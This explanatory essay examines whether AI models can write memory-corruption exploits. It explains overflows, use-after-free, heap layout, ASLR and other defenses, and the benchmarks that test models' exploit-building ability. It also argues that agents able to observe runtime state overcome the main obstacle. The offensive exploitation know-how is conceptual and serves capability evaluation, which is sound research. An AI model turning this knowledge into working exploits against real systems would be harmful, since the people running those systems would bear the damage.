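# Can AI models write working memory-corruption exploits, and is reasoning about the running program the hard part?

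## What a memory-corruption exploit is and what counts as a working one

A memory-corruption exploit is an input that uses a flaw in how a program handles memory to take control of that program. The input may be a web page, a file, a network message or a series of calls to the operating system. The usual targets are programs written in C and C++, such as browsers and operating-system kernels, because in those languages the programmer must keep every memory access within bounds. These attacks date back to at least 1988, when the Morris Worm spread through a buffer overflow.

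Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, now write a good deal of software, and researchers have begun to measure whether they can also write memory-corruption exploits. There is an argument that they should be bad at it, because an exploit depends on facts that exist only once someone has compiled and run the program. Judging that argument requires knowing what an exploit has to accomplish and which different results people call a "working" exploit.

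### Memory and the ways it goes wrong

A running program's memory is a long row of numbered bytes. A byte's number is its address, and a pointer is a stored address. The regions that matter most for exploits are the stack and the heap. The stack holds the local variables of the functions now running, along with each function's return address, which is the place in the code where the processor resumes when the function ends. The heap holds data whose size or lifetime the program determines only while running, such as the text of a document or the objects on a web page. Code called the allocator hands out blocks of heap memory on request, takes back the blocks the program releases, and reuses them.

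Ordinary hardware has no tag to distinguish instructions from user input. *Memory Corruption and Exploit Mitigations*, a set of 2026 course notes from Portland State University, lists this as one of two old design decisions that make memory-corruption bugs possible. Return addresses and pointers also share memory with other data, so an attacker's input can overwrite the values that control what the program does next.

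Three types of flaw are common. In an overflow, the program accesses memory past the end of a block. In a use after free, the program returns a block to the allocator but keeps a pointer to it, then follows that pointer later, when the block may hold something else. In a type confusion, the program treats an object of one type as another, so it may use a plain number as a pointer. In *SoK*, a 2013 survey that became the standard model of these attacks, Szekeres, Payer and colleagues described both overflow and use after free as a pointer becoming invalid and the program then using it. In a newer survey, also called *SoK*, that builds on this model, Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert add bad type conversions and uninitialized pointers to the causes of invalid pointers.

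The original mistake doesn't have to involve memory. The essay *Why exploits prefer memory corruption* gives the example of a browser bug that Manfred Paul used at the 2024 Pwn2Own hacking contest. WebAssembly is a compact format for programs that run inside web pages, and the browser's engine failed to cap the number of types that a WebAssembly module could define. Types defined by the attacker then collided with built-in ones, and the engine generated machine code that lacked a necessary check. A programmer could have made the same logic error in the memory-safe language Rust, yet it led to type confusion. Browser engines are prone to this because their JIT compilers turn code into machine instructions while the program is running.

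According to the same essay, memory corruption accounted for about 60 to 70% of the bugs that defenders caught in real attacks, at least through 2021. The essay takes its explanation from the security researcher Thomas Dullien. A machine with *n* bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states, and a program working as designed enters only a tiny share of them. Triggering the flaw puts the machine into a state that isn't part of the design. The program's instructions keep executing from there, but they now move the machine between states in unplanned ways. If those moves are close enough to random, the machine can reach most states from most others, including one that gives the attacker what they want. This is more an intuition than a proof, and it implies only that a route probably exists, which someone still has to find.

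### From a faulty line to running code

Suppose a document viewer lets documents contain small scripts and users attach comments to pages. When a script deletes a page, the viewer returns the memory holding that page's comments to the allocator, but a list elsewhere still points to one of them. This flaw is an ordinary use after free.

The attacker first has to make the viewer run the faulty code, using a document that contains a comment and a script that deletes the page in the right way. The viewer then follows the stale pointer, reads the leftover bytes, and treats them as an address. That address does not exist, so the viewer crashes when the operating system shuts it down. An input that causes this crash is a proof of concept.

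To go further, the attacker must control what the stale pointer points to. The script can keep creating objects until the allocator places one in the freed block, and the viewer then treats the attacker's bytes as a comment. If a comment has a field that stores the address of its text, the attacker can set that address. Displaying the comment then reads memory at that address, and editing the comment writes to it. A repeatable ability like this is called a primitive. Exploit writers use primitives much as other programmers use a software library. Once reading and writing work, the rest of the exploit depends little on the original bug and can often be reused with a different one.

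Being able to write anywhere in memory is of little use to an attacker who doesn't know what is where, and modern systems shuffle the layout on every run. So in the next stage, the address leak, the attacker looks for a pointer in the memory they can already read and uses it to work out where the program's code is. The attacker can then overwrite a code pointer, which is a stored address that the processor will later jump to. When the viewer next uses that pointer, execution jumps to the address the attacker chose, which must hold useful instructions. Szekeres and colleagues count such an attack as successful once code of the attacker's choosing starts to run, although that code usually has to call the operating system to do anything meaningful. Every stage after the first depends on where things are in memory during that particular run.

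In real exploits, attackers often use one corrupted pointer to corrupt a second, so they go through the early stages several times. Jacobs and colleagues criticize the older model for showing the process as mostly a straight line. Some attacks never take over execution. They overwrite ordinary data, such as the variable that records whether the user is an administrator, and let the program continue as written. Practitioners still divide exploits into stages. Google asks entrants to kernelCTF, its reward program for attacks on the Linux kernel, to document triggering the flaw, converting one primitive into another, leaking addresses and gaining control of execution as separate steps. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) grades AI models on a ladder of 16 such capabilities.

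A crash is low on that ladder because it stops the program, whereas the attacker needs the program to keep running in a state they have chosen. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, that a proof of concept indicates that someone can reach or reproduce a bug, but not whether an attacker could do harm with it. Some exploits also don't involve a crash at any stage of their development. Lee and Brumley observe that flaws in a JIT compiler rarely cause one, because the compiler silently emits wrong machine code instead of making an illegal memory access.

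### What each defense denies the attacker

Mitigations leave the flaw in place and take away something that the next stage needs.

Memory tagging acts earliest. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* described a version in 2025 in which the allocator gives each block a secret tag, and the hardware permits an access only if the request carries the matching tag. Neighboring blocks have different tags, which stops an overflow at the boundary. A block gets a new tag when the allocator reuses it, so the document viewer's stale pointer would fail at its first use. In both cases, the attacker loses the primitive. An overflow that stays inside a single block is not caught, though Apple considers such cases extremely rare. Apple's offensive team tried and failed to rebuild earlier real-world attack chains against the system. That result is encouraging, but it is the vendor's assessment of its own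 product.

A stack canary is a random value placed between a function's local buffers and its return address. The program checks the value before the function returns, so it can detect an overflow that overwrites everything from a buffer through the return address. The check does not detect a write that lands directly on the return address, and it does not protect the heap.

Address space layout randomization, or ASLR, hides where code and data are in memory. Szekeres and colleagues rated it the most comprehensive of the defenses then in wide use, and called address leaks the fundamental attack on it. Non-executable memory stops attackers from running bytes that arrived as data. Attackers respond by chaining fragments of code that the program already contains, which is called return-oriented programming. The 2013 survey lists six real exploits that beat both defenses by leaking an address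 and then reusing existing code. Five targeted programs that run scripts, where the script can read the leaked address and build the rest of the attack as it runs. The sixth targeted a file server and had to send the leaked data back over the network inside a status message.

Control-flow integrity limits where an attacker who has overwritten a code pointer can send execution. Before an indirect jump, the program checks that the target is in a set of valid ones. This check does not stop an attack that changes only ordinary data.

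The last defense, sandboxing, limits what a compromised program can reach. Browsers have more than one sandbox. Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, has an inner one called the V8 heap sandbox. Objects in the engine's heap now hold bounded positions in a table instead of raw addresses, so a corrupted object cannot point to arbitrary locations in the process's memory. An outer sandbox separates that process from the rest of the computer. An attacker who starts from a web page must escape both to get that far.

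### Four questions that sound alike

People who ask whether AI can hack software may have any of these in mind:

1. Can a model find a flaw that nobody has reported?
2. Given a known flaw, can it produce an input that triggers a crash?
3. Given a known flaw, can it build an exploit?
4. Can it find an unknown flaw in a fully defended product and exploit that?

An answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) lists finding the vulnerability and developing a reliable exploit as separate bottlenecks for an attacker, and a model could plausibly help with the first long before it could help with the second. Some well-known tests go no further than question two. For example, CyberGym, which includes 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 software projects, counts a task as solved mainly when the model's input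 reproduces the crash.

Two benchmarks from 2026 deal with question three. ExploitBench gives the model 41 known flaws in V8, each with a short description and the patch that fixed it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) has 898 tasks from ordinary applications, V8 and the Linux kernel. It supplies an input that already triggers the flaw and by default withholds the patch. The model therefore doesn't have to find the flaw in either benchmark, and in ExploitGym most of the work of reproducing it is also done.

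An N-day is an already disclosed vulnerability, usually with a patch available, and a zero-day is one unknown to the software's maintainers. In practice, the definition of a zero-day varies. Google's kernelCTF treats a bug as a zero-day only if the main Linux source tree contains no fix and nobody has disclosed it in any form, including in an automated bug report. Google's program for V8, v8CTF, counts an exploit as a zero-day submission if the entrant also reported the bug behind it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Bug Bounty Program Expands to Chrome V8, Google Cloud*. Exploiting an N-day still takes skill. Lee and Brumley note that each bug in their set carries a $10,000 bounty under v8CTF for the first working exploit against the deployed version.

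### Agents, scaffolds and budgets

In most recent tests, the model works as an agent. It can call tools, such as a command line or a debugger, read the results and decide what to do next, over hundreds of steps. The scaffold is the software that provides the tools and instructions and manages the model's memory. Commercial examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. A score depends on both the model and the scaffold, so Lee and Brumley first ran every model in the same simple scaffold, which they built themselves and which had six tools.

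The budget matters about as much. ExploitGym allowed two hours per task in its main runs, while ExploitBench allowed 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one tool call. Lee and Brumley defend the turn limit by arguing that a time limit penalizes a model whose provider is slow that day, and they point out that the number of turns varied roughly eightfold among models under ExploitGym's time limit. But a real attacker cares about hours and dollars, so neither unit is obviously right. A model that fails within either budget might succeed with a larger one.

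### What "working" can mean

Every test needs an oracle, an automatic check of whether the exploit succeeded. Often it checks for a flag, a secret string that the attacker can read only after breaking in. In ExploitGym, an AI judge also reviews whether the model used the intended flaw or got in some other way. Standards otherwise vary a good deal, so the table compares the two benchmarks with Google's two reward programs and the rules that Trend Micro published for Pwn2Own Ireland 2026, a contest for human researchers.

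| Test | Target | Defenses | Success required |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Applications, V8's test shell, Linux kernel | Off in the main runs, on in a follow-up | One captured flag, through the intended flaw |
| ExploitBench | V8's test shell | On, including the V8 heap sandbox | Three rounds out of three, with a new memory layout each time |
| v8CTF | The V8 version Google deploys | As deployed | At least 80% of runs, each under five minutes |
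| kernelCTF | Linux kernel builds on Google's servers | Vary by target | One captured flag; 90% of runs for a bonus; 70% on the most hardened target |
| Pwn2Own | Shipped phones, printers and other products | On, with full sandbox escape unless a category says otherwise | One success in three ten-minute attempts |

The same exploit can pass under one of these rules and fail under another. Suppose an exploit works four times in ten, with each try independent of the last. It would win at Pwn2Own about 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78), fall well short of v8CTF's threshold, and pass any single ExploitBench grading only about 6% of the time (0.4³). In ExploitGym, where the agent may reset the target and try again, it would very likely succeed eventually. Which rule is fairest depends on the attack. An attacker who can retry against a server that restarts itself can tolerate a low success rate.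 Cheng and colleagues point out that buyers and sellers of real exploits value stability, because an attacker may get only one attempt.

A model can write a reliable exploit without being able to do so consistently. ExploitBench requires an exploit to pass three rounds without failing, but its headline figures use the model's best result from three separate runs, so a model that fails twice and then produces a reliable exploit gets full marks for that bug.

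The last difference is between a test shell and a shipped product. Both benchmarks attack V8 through d8, a small program that runs the engine without the browser around it. Code execution in d8 is a serious result, which Cheng and colleagues compare to taking control of an entire browser tab. But the outer sandbox still protects the rest of the computer, and escaping it generally takes another vulnerability and another exploit. An entrant who controlled only the tab would win nothing at Pwn2Own when the rules require a full sandbox escape.

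## Why an exploit depends on facts that the source code does not contain

Security engineers who work with language models commonly say that memory-corruption exploits should be hard for models because the source code doesn't contain all the facts an exploit depends on. In an October 2025 comment on the forum Hacker News, retr0reg, who works on memory security at the startup Pwno, argued that finding some facts about a memory flaw requires looking at a particular state of the program's heap, stack and registers (small stores inside the processor). Even the version of the standard C library affects the heap. In retr0reg's view, attacks on websites suit models better because an agent can send a request and easily see whether it worked.

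As early as 2011, Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues wrote in *AEG* that exploits depend on stack frames, memory addresses and other details "unavailable at the source code level". More recently, Wang and colleagues drew a similar contrast between exploitation and benchmarks that mainly test reasoning about source code. In *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?* (2026), Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama tested agents on hacking-contest puzzles and suggested that the main obstacle is hidden runtime state rather than the type of flaw.

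Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. An exploit works only if it fits the runtime state of the program it attacks.
2. The source code does not contain that state.
3. Guessing the state almost always fails, and a mistake at one stage ruins the stages after it.
4. A language model has to predict the state from code, because it cannot look.

If all four hold, language models should rarely produce working exploits. Short versions of the argument usually leave out premise 4.

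### Exploits as programs for an accidental machine

The best theoretical support for premise 1 is *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (Dullien, 2017). Dullien starts from the machine that a developer has in mind, a set of states and the permitted moves between them. His example is a server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of passwords and secrets and releases a secret only in return for its password. No such machine exists in hardware, so the developer writes a program that imitates it on an ordinary processor. Some arrangements of the processor's memory correspond to states of the intended machine, and others occur briefly during moves between those states. Dullien calls all the remaining arrangements weird states.

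Once a flaw has pushed the program into a weird state, each further input triggers some piece of the program's code, so the attacker can use inputs as instructions. These instructions control a computer called the "weird machine", and an exploit is a program for it. The attacker picks a good starting point, triggers the flaw, then sends the inputs that break a security rule. Practitioners used the term informally before Dullien defined it. According to Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?*, it first referred to using crafted inputs to find and program an execution model inside the target.

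This machine's instructions arise from the particular code and weird state, and they are undocumented, so the attacker has to discover what each one does. The attacker also can't tell in advance how many states are reachable.

Dullien shows how much depends on implementation details by building two versions of the password server that behave identically in normal use. One keeps its pairs in a flat array, and the other in linked lists, where each record holds a pointer to the next. He then lets the attacker flip one bit of memory at any moment, anywhere outside the registers. In the linked-list version, one flip makes a pointer land one cell off, so the server starts reading records at the wrong cell. An ordinary request then causes it to overwrite another user's password with a number the attacker knows. In the flat-array version, he proves that the flip helps the attacker no more than about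 10,000 extra ordinary requests would, when there are more than four billion possible passwords.

So an exploit has to fit the implementation and its current state, as premise 1 requires, but the fit doesn't have to be exact. Dullien doubts that randomness can stop an attacker who repeatedly attacks the same target, because some sequences of inputs probably work without exact knowledge of the state.

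### What the compiler decides

Processors run machine code, which a compiler produces from the source code, settling many details that the programmer never wrote down. The title of *WYSINWYX* (Balakrishnan, Reps and colleagues, 2005) names this problem and stands for "What You See Is Not What You eXecute". The printed version of *WYSINWYX* (2008) describes a program that clears sensitive data from a block of memory just before releasing it. The program looks safe in the source code, but the compiler's optimizer deletes the clearing step because nothing reads the block afterwards, so the data stays on the heap. Developers found a similar flaw in Windows in 2002.

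Compilation can also make a flaw harmless. Avgerinos and colleagues give the example of a program that copies 12 bytes from one buffer into a 10-byte buffer. A modern compiler would round both buffers up to 16 bytes, so the copy would do no damage. When an overflow does reach other variables, the compiler's memory layout determines which ones it overwrites. An exploit for one build may therefore fail against a build from another compiler.

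A JIT compiler makes these decisions while the program is running. V8 first runs a function as baseline code, then replaces that with optimized code once the function has run often enough. The optimizing compiler leaves out checks that its analysis finds unnecessary, and the analysis is sometimes wrong. Hacktron's *i let claude opus to write me a chrome exploit* describes a 2026 flaw of this kind, in which the optimized code lacked a bounds check that the baseline code had. The function could therefore become unsafe after enough calls, with no change to its source.

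Someone who has the compiled program can find all of this with a disassembler, which turns the program back into readable instructions. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) told an agent to analyze a driver using a decompiler, a tool that reconstructs approximate source code, but by accident the decompiler wasn't running. The agent switched to a basic disassembler and still found flaws.

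### Where the allocator puts things

The compiled program doesn't determine where objects will go on the heap. Heelan, Melham and Kroening (2018) point out in *Automatic Heap Layout Manipulation for Exploitation* that the C standard doesn't specify the order of successive allocations in memory. Each allocator follows definite rules, but where it places an object depends on every earlier request.

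In this example, an allocator has eight slots of equal size, numbered 1 to 8. It reuses the most recently released slot. If there is no released slot to reuse, it takes the lowest-numbered slot that the program has never used. The document viewer from the previous section starts up and then opens the attacker's document. This time the document makes the viewer create a buffer that overflows into the next slot, and then a comment that stores an address the attacker wants to overwrite. The two runs below differ only in whether the viewer displays an update notice before the document opens.

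| Request | Slot without the notice | Slot with the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Create menu | 1 | 1 |
| Create splash screen | 2 | 2 |
| Create progress bar | 3 | 3 |
| Create toolbar | 4 | 4 |
| Release progress bar | 3 becomes free | 3 becomes free |
| Release splash screen | 2 becomes free | 2 becomes free |
| Create update notice | (none) | 2 |
| Create flawed buffer | 2 | 3 |
| Create comment | 3 | 5 |

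Without the notice, the comment sits directly after the buffer, and the overflow overwrites it as the attacker intended. With the notice, the toolbar sits there instead and the comment is out of reach in slot 5, so the same document corrupts the toolbar and probably crashes the viewer. The result also depends on when the viewer creates the notice. If it had created the notice before everything else, each object would have moved up by one slot, and the buffer and comment would still be adjacent.

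The attacker can fix this by having the document create two filler objects before the buffer. Without the notice, the fillers go into slots 2 and 3, the buffer into 5 and the comment into 6. With the notice, the fillers go into 3 and 5, the buffer into 6 and the comment into 7. The buffer and the comment are side by side in both runs, so the attacker no longer needs to know whether the notice appeared. Real exploits often rely on larger versions of this trick. The attacker still has to know the allocator's rules and roughly how many slots may be free.

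Real histories are much longer than nine requests. Heelan and colleagues recorded the memory requests that several language interpreters make while starting up, before an attacker can influence them. PHP made 571 requests to its own allocator, and Ruby made 70,895 to the system's. The attacker also can't send requests to the allocator directly. They have to find operations in the program that request or release memory, and most of these also make requests the attacker doesn't want.

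Many real allocators also keep blocks in separate pools according to size or purpose. Bajaj and colleagues saw an agent misjudge this while working on a Linux kernel exploit. It tried to refill a freed block with objects that the kernel allocates from other pools, and it switched to the right approach only after the researchers explained the allocator's state.

### Caches

Allocators reuse recently freed blocks because the processor probably still has a copy of that memory in its cache, which is faster to access. Many allocators also keep a separate list of recently freed blocks for each processor core or each thread (one of several sequences of instructions that a program runs at the same time). If one thread frees a block and another then requests one of the same size, the second thread may get a different block, because the freed one is on the first thread's list. Placement then depends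 on which thread or core handled each request, and the operating system can move threads between cores at any moment.

The processor's caches affect how long a program takes but normally not what it computes. Reading from a cache takes about a nanosecond, while reading from main memory takes roughly a hundred. When an exploit depends on a race between two threads to reach a piece of memory first, a slow read in one thread can decide the outcome. *How Exploits Impact Computer Science Theory*, a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, introduces work by Benjamin and colleagues that extends the idea of weird machines to these timing effects inside the processor.

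### Randomization and concurrency

Someone with the compiled program, the allocator's rules and a complete history of requests could in principle work out the heap's layout. But they couldn't work out the random addresses ASLR chooses for a run by reasoning about the code. Addresses can shift even with ASLR turned off. Avgerinos and colleagues note that launching a program through a longer file path changes its memory layout, because the system copies the command line onto the stack.

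Concurrency also makes a program unpredictable, because the source fixes the order of steps within each thread but not how the steps of two threads interleave. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a flaw may appear in only a few of them. Bajaj and colleagues found a Linux flaw that is triggered only when one thread adds an entry to a list, within a tight window, while another is working through it. The flaw survived from January 2022 to March 2026 despite continuous automated testing. Even after their tools produced a crash, they could not reliably reproduce it. Their agent suspected a race and wrote a proof of concept to check, which took several hours and many failed attempts. This is some evidence that timing is not beyond a model's reach, though the agent had a kernel to run its attempts on.

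Premise 2 therefore holds, but the facts missing from the source code are of different kinds. An attacker can find the compiler's decisions in the executable. An allocator's behavior depends on its rules and on a history of allocations and frees that the attacker may not know. Random addresses and thread timing don't exist until the program runs.

### The odds of guessing

If ASLR randomizes 28 bits of a memory region's address, the region has 2²⁸ (about 268 million) equally likely positions. An attacker guessing blindly once per second, with a new layout after every crash, would need eight and a half years on average to find the right one.

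A single leaked address removes nearly all of this uncertainty, because ASLR usually moves a region as a unit and the distances inside it stay the same. Suppose the compiled file puts function A 5,000 bytes from the start of the region and function B at 9,000. If the attacker learns that A is at address 73,005,000 in this run, B must be at 73,009,000. The exploit's author can write code that adds 4,000 to the leaked address of A without knowing either address in advance.

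A leaked address reveals only where its own region is, because ASLR places the others separately. Jacobs and colleagues therefore distinguish between knowing where a program's code is and where its data is. Attackers usually locate the code by leaking a code pointer and the data by leaking a data pointer. Some defenses also shuffle the code within a region, so the attacker has to read the code itself.

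Errors also accumulate across the steps of an exploit. If an exploit has five steps and each works 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole exploit works 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time. At 95% per step, it works 77% of the time. A moderate improvement at each step more than doubles the success rate, so small per-step differences between two models could look like a jump in ability.

This arithmetic assumes one try at each step. If an attacker can detect a failed step and repeat it once, the success rate rises from 80% to 96% per step, and to about 82% for the whole chain. But failures on the heap can go undetected. Fujiwara and colleagues describe a puzzle in which triggering the flaw also corrupted the allocator's list of free blocks. The agent's later steps failed as a result, and it kept retrying them without recognizing the cause. Premise 3 is therefore right about blind guesses,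 but much weaker where the attacker can get a leak or see what went wrong.

### Exploit generation before language models

Researchers had automated parts of exploit writing long before language models could help, and their tools faced the same missing facts.

AEG, short for automatic exploit generation, was the system that Avgerinos and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon University. They defined an exploit as an input ε that satisfies

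Π_bug(ε) ∧ Π_exploit(ε) = true.

An exploit's input must make the program violate memory safety and then pass execution to the attacker's code. AEG handled the first requirement with symbolic execution, which treats the input as unknown, follows paths through the program, and collects the conditions an input must meet to take each path. The second required runtime state, so AEG ran the compiled program on the crashing input, stopped at the faulty function, and read the relevant addresses with a debugger. A solver then looked for bytes that met both requirements, and AEG ran the result to check that it opened a command shell.

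AEG produced 16 exploits for 14 open-source programs, taking just under two minutes each on average. Two used previously unreported flaws. Ten needed no hints, and a person had to supply part of the input for the other six. AEG worked on a greatly simplified problem. It handled only stack overflows and format-string flaws, in which a program treats a user's text as formatting instructions. It did not address ASLR or non-executable memory, and each exploit was built for a single system configuration.

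Avgerinos and colleagues expected heap overflows to be "a straight-forward extension" of their solver-based method, but heap overflows turned out to be harder. Sean Heelan had worked on a similar method for his 2009 master's thesis. In his later doctoral work, *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters*, he wrote that the method suits targets with few protections, such as some internet-connected devices, but isn't a reasonable way to produce exploits for real-world software in general.

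In 2018, he and his colleagues treated heap layout as a separate problem. Their search generates a partly random sequence of requests to the allocator, runs it, measures the distance between the two blocks that need to be adjacent, and tries again until they are. It doesn't need a model of how the allocator works. They assumed that the attacker knows the heap's starting state, the allocator uses no randomness, and nothing else is using the heap.

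Under those assumptions, the method solved 99 to 100% of artificial tests for two allocators and 72% for a third that groups blocks by size. Adding one stray allocation cut the rates to between 46 and 52%, and adding four cut them to between 33 and 41%. The researchers then built a version for the PHP interpreter, called SHRIKE, which solved 21 of 30 layout problems based on real flaws. It solved all 15 problems without stray allocations, but only 6 of the 15 with them. Successful searches took about 720,000 attempts and under ten minutes on average. A person still had to design the rest of the exploit.

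How much the assumptions matter depends on the attack. Someone who already has an account on a computer and wants more privileges can often tell what happened on the heap beforehand, but someone attacking a remote server usually can't. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) has since tested language-model agents on a harder version of the problem, with constraints that included an unknown starting heap.

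### The missing premise about observation

Both of these tools got runtime state by running the program, as human experts do. Heelan and colleagues describe experts studying an allocator's code and then inspecting its data structures at run time. In their threat model, Jacobs and colleagues assume that the attacker has the source code and can run the program as often as they like. People would mostly fail too if they had to work from source code alone.

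The first three premises show that an exploit must account for runtime state and that blind guesses at that state fail. They limit language models only if premise 4 is also true, meaning that a model must predict the state because it cannot observe it. Premise 4 is true of a model answering from source code alone, but not of an agent with a shell and a debugger, which can run the program, inspect its state and revise the exploit.

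Li, Che and colleagues (2026) write in *Execution-State-Aware LLM Reasoning for Automated Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation* that models working without observing how memory and variables change tend to invent inputs that look plausible but fail when run. Their system feeds back to the model which conditions in the code its last input failed to meet. It solved up to 52.8% more tasks than the best earlier agent, although a task required only a crash at the right place. retr0reg drew a similar lesson and proposed giving models an interactive environment in which to check their findings.

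Observation has a limit of its own, because attackers normally inspect their own copy of a program and not the victim's. How much that helps depends on the kind of state:

| Runtime state | What a test copy reveals about the victim's run |
|---|---|
| Compiled layout | Everything, if the build is the same |
| When the JIT compiler acts | Most of it, for the same engine version and a similar workload |
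| Placement on the heap | The rules, but the actual layout only if the request histories match |
| Random addresses | Distances within a region, but not its position |
| Thread timing | Roughly how often a given order occurs |

The exploit has to find or work around the remaining facts while it runs. It can leak an address, use filler objects to make several layouts equivalent, or repeat a race until it wins. Writing this code takes skill, but the model doesn't need to know the state of the victim's memory in advance. *Aftershock* (2026) documents Android exploits in which agents handled both memory layout and timing with production defenses on.

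## Tests in which models could not run the program

Without tools, a language model cannot observe a running program and has to predict its state. Several benchmarks remove the tools on purpose, to measure how well models can work out what code does by reading it. The first studies of exploit writing came close to this situation, because the model could not run anything itself and saw at most what a script or a person passed back.

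### Short functions

*CRUXEval* (2024), the usual starting point, is a benchmark of 800 Python functions. In its output task, the model is given a function and an input and must give the exact output. For example, if a function drops the even numbers from a list and reverses the rest, the output for [3, 4, 7] is [7, 3]. In its input task, the model is given the function and an output and must find an input that produces it, which is a little closer to an exploit writer's problem.

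The functions are 3 to 13 lines long. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) says that a language model wrote them and the researchers then removed those that needed complex arithmetic or many steps. An undergraduate-level programmer could work out the rest in their head, according to *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Even so, in January 2024 the best open-source models got 44% of the outputs and 47% of the inputs right.

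A later benchmark, REval, tests whether a model can tell which lines of a program execute, what value a variable has after a given line, which statement runs next, and what the program returns. It also penalizes a correct answer if the model missed an earlier question that the answer depends on, since that suggests a guess.

Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025), in *CWM*, then trained a 32-billion-parameter model, Code World Model, specifically to predict execution. The team recorded the local variables after each line in more than 120 million Python functions and trained the model on these records. On the output task of CRUXEval, it scored 94.3% when it could first reason in ordinary language, 87.7% when it wrote out the variables line by line, and 66.6% when it had to answer immediately. Open models mostly failed this benchmark in early 2024, but by late 2025 it was nearly solved, provided that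 the model could write down its intermediate steps.

### Longer runs and loops

High scores on 13-line functions don't carry over to long runs. In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) tested Code World Model on programs that repeatedly shuffle the values of five variables, and asked for the final values. Accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. Usually, the model had copied out the wrong next instruction, which made every later value wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct instruction at each step, the model was still 90% accurate after 128 steps.

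Text strings were a separate weakness. They made up 46% of the outputs in CRUXEval but 73% of the model's wrong answers. Rahmani also selected 15 string functions that the model handled correctly about 95% of the time when each appeared alone. If errors were independent, the model should get a chain of five right about 79% of the time (0.953⁵ ≈ 0.79), but it did so only 25% of the time. This is probably because language models process text in chunks called tokens, and the same characters can be split differently depending on the surrounding text. Exploits often need exact sequences of bytes, so I expect this weakness would matter for a model assembling them without a tool, though Rahmani did not test that.

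The most informative recent test is from *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026). Researchers from the company Intent Computing and two US universities built 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to programming contests. Each program came with one input that led to a shorter run and another that led to a longer one. The models had to predict the exact output of each run without tools. For the longer run, they also had to give the values of certain variables at a set point inside a loop and just after the loop ended. In one case, the program goes through its loop five times on the short input and around 1,002 times on the long one, and the model has to give the values of three variables just before pass 502.

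| Model | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | Variables inside the loop | Variables after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |

The first four rows are for models that reasoned at length before answering. A longer input can also change the path through the program, the size of the numbers and the length of the answer, so the drop from the second column to the third isn't due to length alone. Still, the models clearly did worse on longer inputs. In 2,397 comparisons on identical Python source, 528 answers went from right to wrong with the longer input, while only 147 went from wrong to right.

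The hardest cases used a routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 6 of the 120 questions about it, but none of the 60 about variables. The other models answered none correctly. These results cover only one routine, but it is the only library code in the benchmark.

Models predicted some runtime state correctly in these tests, but not reliably enough to build an exploit on. At 65% accuracy per value, a model would get three independent values correct only about 27% of the time.

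Models also do worse when code behaves in unfamiliar ways. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) gave open-source coding models the formal rules of a small C-like language and had them predict whether a program would run or stop with an error, such as a division by zero. Accuracy was lower on the two sets of longer, more complex programs (median lengths of 106 and 786 lines) than on human-written programs (median 19 lines). It was especially poor when the rules swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that a plus sign meant subtraction. The models tended to use the symbols' usual meanings instead of the rules in the prompt.

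Exploit writers face something similar, because a program in a weird state no longer does what its source code suggests. The analogy is loose, since the processor's rules stay the same.

### How close these tests come to memory

None of the tests so far involves addresses or the layout of memory. Code World Model's training records covered local variables in Python but left out global variables and effects outside the function. The October 2026 benchmark includes C++, where GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as in Python, but the questions concern outputs and named variables, not where the program stores them.

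A few benchmarks use code closer to what the processor runs. In one task from *Can Large Language Models Understand Intermediate Representations in Compilers?* (2025), models read partly compiled programs and predict, without running them, which statements about them are true. *BinMetric* (2025) covers fully compiled programs. Its tasks include turning machine code back into a more readable form, explaining it, recognizing algorithms and writing assembly code, but not predicting what memory contains during a run.

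One example in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) involves memory layout in C. A program writes 41 bytes into a 40-byte structure on the stack, and the model has to judge whether every memory access stays in bounds. Devstral 2 (123 billion parameters) correctly worked out the size of the structure and noticed that the write went one byte too far. It then dismissed the problem, reasoning that the extra byte would still land on the stack and would not cause a crash. The model understood the layout well enough, but it considered whether the program would crash instead of whether the write was in bounds. This single example doesn't indicate how often models misunderstand the layout or apply the wrong criterion.

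Predicting a heap layout would be harder, but the skill is partly the same. A model would have to track which block is where, much as it tracks five variables through a series of shuffles. The list of requests may be long, however. PHP makes 571 requests at start-up, several times the number of steps at which Code World Model's accuracy collapsed.

### Early attempts at writing exploits

Studies of exploit writing test the argument more directly, although the models in the three main ones date from early 2025 or before.

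*Good News for Script Kiddies?* (Jin, Fu and Li, 2025) tested five models on five exercises from SEED Labs, a public collection of security teaching labs. The exercises covered a buffer overflow, an attack that reuses library code, a format-string flaw and two race conditions, one of which involved files rather than memory. The strongest model tested was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

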